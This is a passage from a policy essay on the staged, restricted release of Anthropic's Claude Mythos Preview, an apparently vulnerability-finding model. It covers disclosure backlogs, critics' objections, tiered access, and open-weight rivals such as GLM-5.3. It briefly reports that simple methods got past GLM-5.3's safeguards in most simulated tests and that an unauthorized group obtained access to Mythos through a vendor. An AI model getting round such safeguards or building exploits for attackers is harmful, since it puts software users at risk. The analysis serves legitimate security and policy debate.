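Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds some rules for findings made by AI. Anthropic labels them as such, includes a suggested patch when it has one, and tries to agree with a project on a pace before sending it many reports. It sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who have asked for them.

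While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of its details, which is a short string computed from the document describing them. Nobody can practically work out the document from the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic did not change the finding, though outsiders cannot use the hash to check beforehand that the flaw is real.

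### Why patching became the limit

By May 22, Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

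Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to confirm each one, explain it and repair it without breaking the program. The volunteers who maintain many open-source projects were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said he was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

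Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only patched flaws, it understates the typical time because it leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within their 90 days, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the new reports were adding to an overloaded system.

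Later figures let us test the first reason. The security engineer Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals for flaws of every severity on May 22 in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on November 2.

| Flaws of all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
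| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. By November, all 1,596 flaws reported before May 22 were well past 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had been for these flaws, about 60% would still have lacked a known patch. Some of the flaws may have been duplicates; *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals. Still, the early date of the May figures can explain only part of the delay.

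Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This estimate is rough, since more than half of the reports went out without an outside check and may contain false alarms.

Most of the flaws in the backlog also might never have harmed anyone. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities. That share could rise, however, since attackers ignored many flaws partly because exploits took so much work, and models like Mythos Preview reduce that work.

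Companies can patch their own code much faster. Anthropic's customers used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said they were faster largely because they did not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This suggests that the main shortage is people with the authority and time to change the software, since models can already draft many patches.

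Disclosure deadlines do little about this shortage. They also start only when the vendor receives the report, so they don't apply to flaws still waiting in Anthropic's queue. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked capacity.

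Anthropic also missed some of its deadlines, as it later acknowledged. In June VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. Publishing on time might have hurried some maintainers, but it would also have exposed users of projects that could not fix their flaws in time.

In June, about 20 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, joined the Linux Foundation's new Akrites project to give maintainers more help. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), it gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and a single disclosure process. This could spare small projects from handling every report alone, though someone still has to understand each project's code well enough to fix it.

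### Schneier, Swire and Aisle

Bruce Schneier, who had defended the publication of Blaze's lock attack in 2003, broadly approved of the decision to hold Mythos Preview back. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security), he wrote that the decision was largely the responsible disclosure he and his colleagues had wanted for years. The largest vendors could patch before attackers caught up.

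But he thought Anthropic had shown the public only its best results. It had reported that contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but not how often the model raised false alarms. Other researchers had found that models able to detect nearly every real flaw also reported flaws in code that was already patched. If a model raised thousands of false alarms, many skilled people would still have to check its work.

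The May figures show that reviewers rejected fewer than one in ten of the serious findings they checked. But they agreed that a finding was high or critical much less often than the 89% figure had suggested, so Schneier was right to suspect that the first examples made the model look better than it was. By November, the share of reviewed findings that were real had risen to 94.2%. Firms had reviewed only about a sixth of all the suspected flaws, though, and they gave priority to the most serious, so the rest may contain more mistakes.

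Schneier was still dissatisfied in June, when he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy" about the small number of patches and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. There are few patches largely because maintainers are overloaded. His objection about trust is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the findings are while most of them are secret.

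He also thought that roughly 50 organizations were too few. Mythos Preview would probably work best on popular software, which appears often in its training data, and worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knew one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness, while defenders with the same knowledge had no access. He wanted Anthropic to include more academic researchers and specialists.

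In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of these partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. But the program favored widely used systems, which left out many small ones. Schools, hospitals and utilities often run old software for which no patch exists, so they would gain little even if a vendor learned of a flaw early.

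Schneier's last objection was that a private company was deciding which infrastructure to defend first. People who depended on a neglected system would suffer the consequences without having had a say. He called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and paid access for academic researchers. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed a neutral release board in 2021 for similar reasons.

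Governments had some informal influence. The Trump administration reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organizations, and Anthropic consulted US officials before the June expansion. European governments had less influence, and some questioned why an American company should make decisions that affected their national security.

Peter Swire, who modeled when secrecy helps defenders, was less alarmed than Anthropic. He told Scientific American that the announcement of Mythos was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors considered Mythos more or less what they had expected. He pointed out that security companies and corporate security officials have good reason to emphasize the worst outcomes. He still wanted every defender to take Mythos seriously, because it could make a known flaw easier to exploit, but he expected far less harm than the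 worst predictions suggested.

According to Schneier, the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. If attackers could already find the same flaws with those models, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders less protection than it seemed to.

However, repeating a published example is easier than searching millions of lines of code without knowing whether they contain a flaw, because the person repeating it knows there is one to find. Aisle's result also concerns finding flaws more than exploiting them, and exploiting them is where Mythos Preview had improved most on Anthropic's earlier model. The result is better evidence for patching quickly than for releasing the stronger model. Vendors needed to patch the flawed programs quickly whether or not Anthropic kept Mythos private.

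### Restricted models and a safeguarded public version

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that it too would withhold a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program, like Glasswing, was meant to help defenders prepare before attackers had similar tools. By late summer, both companies required organizations to register before using their most capable models for finding exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

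In June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. It used the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), filters in Fable 5 look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Other filters are meant to stop people from collecting large numbers of answers to train a copy.

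On June 2 Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It released Fable 5 within the next nine days, with safeguards that deliberately blocked too much, and admitted that some harmless questions would go to the weaker model. This protects the public but makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders, because a request to test a company's own software can look just like a request to attack it.

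Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply for versions with fewer restrictions. On October 6 it divided this program into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The arrangement began as a delay before release and became a permanent system in which users get different model capabilities depending on who they are. Coordinated disclosure has no real equivalent, since everyone eventually learns the details of a disclosed flaw.

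### The comparison with GPT-2

Jack Clark is a link between the two decisions. He explained GPT-2's staged release to the US Congress in June 2019 as OpenAI's policy director, and later co-founded Anthropic. But the two cases differ on most of the points that made OpenAI's analogy weak.

| | GPT-2 in 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None for most of the feared misuses | The maintainers of each flawed program |
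| Patch | None | Possible for most flaws, though not for the model |
| Evidence of danger at the start | Sample texts and a list of possible misuses | Examples of patched flaws, test results and hashes of secret findings |
| Early recipients | Four research organizations by August | About 50 organizations in April, many of them vendors, and about 150 more from June |
| End of the delay | OpenAI published the full weights after nine months | Anthropic released a safeguarded model of the same class after two months, and kept the weights private |

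The most important difference is that a Glasswing partner could find a flaw in its own product, repair it and send the repair to its customers. OpenAI's partners could measure how convincing GPT-2's text was, but they could not protect most readers from it. Just Security considered the Glasswing approach "uniquely effective" for cyber risks because the same ability helps people both attack and patch software. It expected other dangerous abilities to need different responses.

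Anthropic also had better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, although outsiders could check only part of it. A skeptic in 2019 could reasonably think that OpenAI was exaggerating what GPT-2 might do. In 2026 maintainers had received reports of real flaws and fixed them, so the basic danger was no longer hypothetical. Swire and Aisle still questioned how much Mythos Preview added to what existing models could do.

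GPT-2's release had a clearer end, because once the weights were public, everyone had the same model and OpenAI could no longer control it. Anthropic can keep watching for misuse of Mythos and close accounts, but only while it controls access. At least one unauthorized group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors in the first weeks. Each additional partner helps defense but also adds another place from which access to such a capable tool can leak.

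### How long the head start lasts

A head start helps defenders only until attackers can get a comparable model without the safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of one, GLM-5.3, by early September, about three months after that forecast and roughly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

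Z.ai copied the idea of early access on a much smaller scale, first giving the model to vetted security partners for two weeks. Two weeks is about Anthropic's average time for patching one serious flaw, and the partners also had to find and check the flaws.

In late September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights private, so they had an interest in emphasizing the risk.

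The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was strong. The model completed three of 13 complicated attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported in October that it was still behind the leading models. That gap is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because the leading models had improved since April.

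Tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2, give a more independent estimate of the gap. Z.ai released it in June, and CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Britain's AISI found the same on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 only matched a model from November 2025. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

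Measures of general ability give similar or shorter gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months in September. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on December 3. General scores are only a rough guide to hacking ability, but a developer that withholds a new model today should probably plan for a head start of three to seven months.

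A large vendor can find and fix many flaws in five months. Mozilla fixed hundreds within weeks, and Glasswing's partners together found more than 10,000 serious ones in their own software in the first month. But five months was too short for open-source projects with few volunteers. About two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, thousands of flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

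Leading developers can renew this head start of a few months each time they build a stronger model. Mozilla noted that the gap between closed and open models resets with every release cycle. If the leading developers keep giving defenders access first, defenders could stay a few months ahead indefinitely. However, defenders would have to patch continuously, and one developer could end the advantage by publishing a leading model immediately.

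By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. Blanco reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of known serious attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster and fits Swire's expectation of limited harm. But as with GPT-2, it is weak evidence of safety, because investigators may not learn which model an attacker used.
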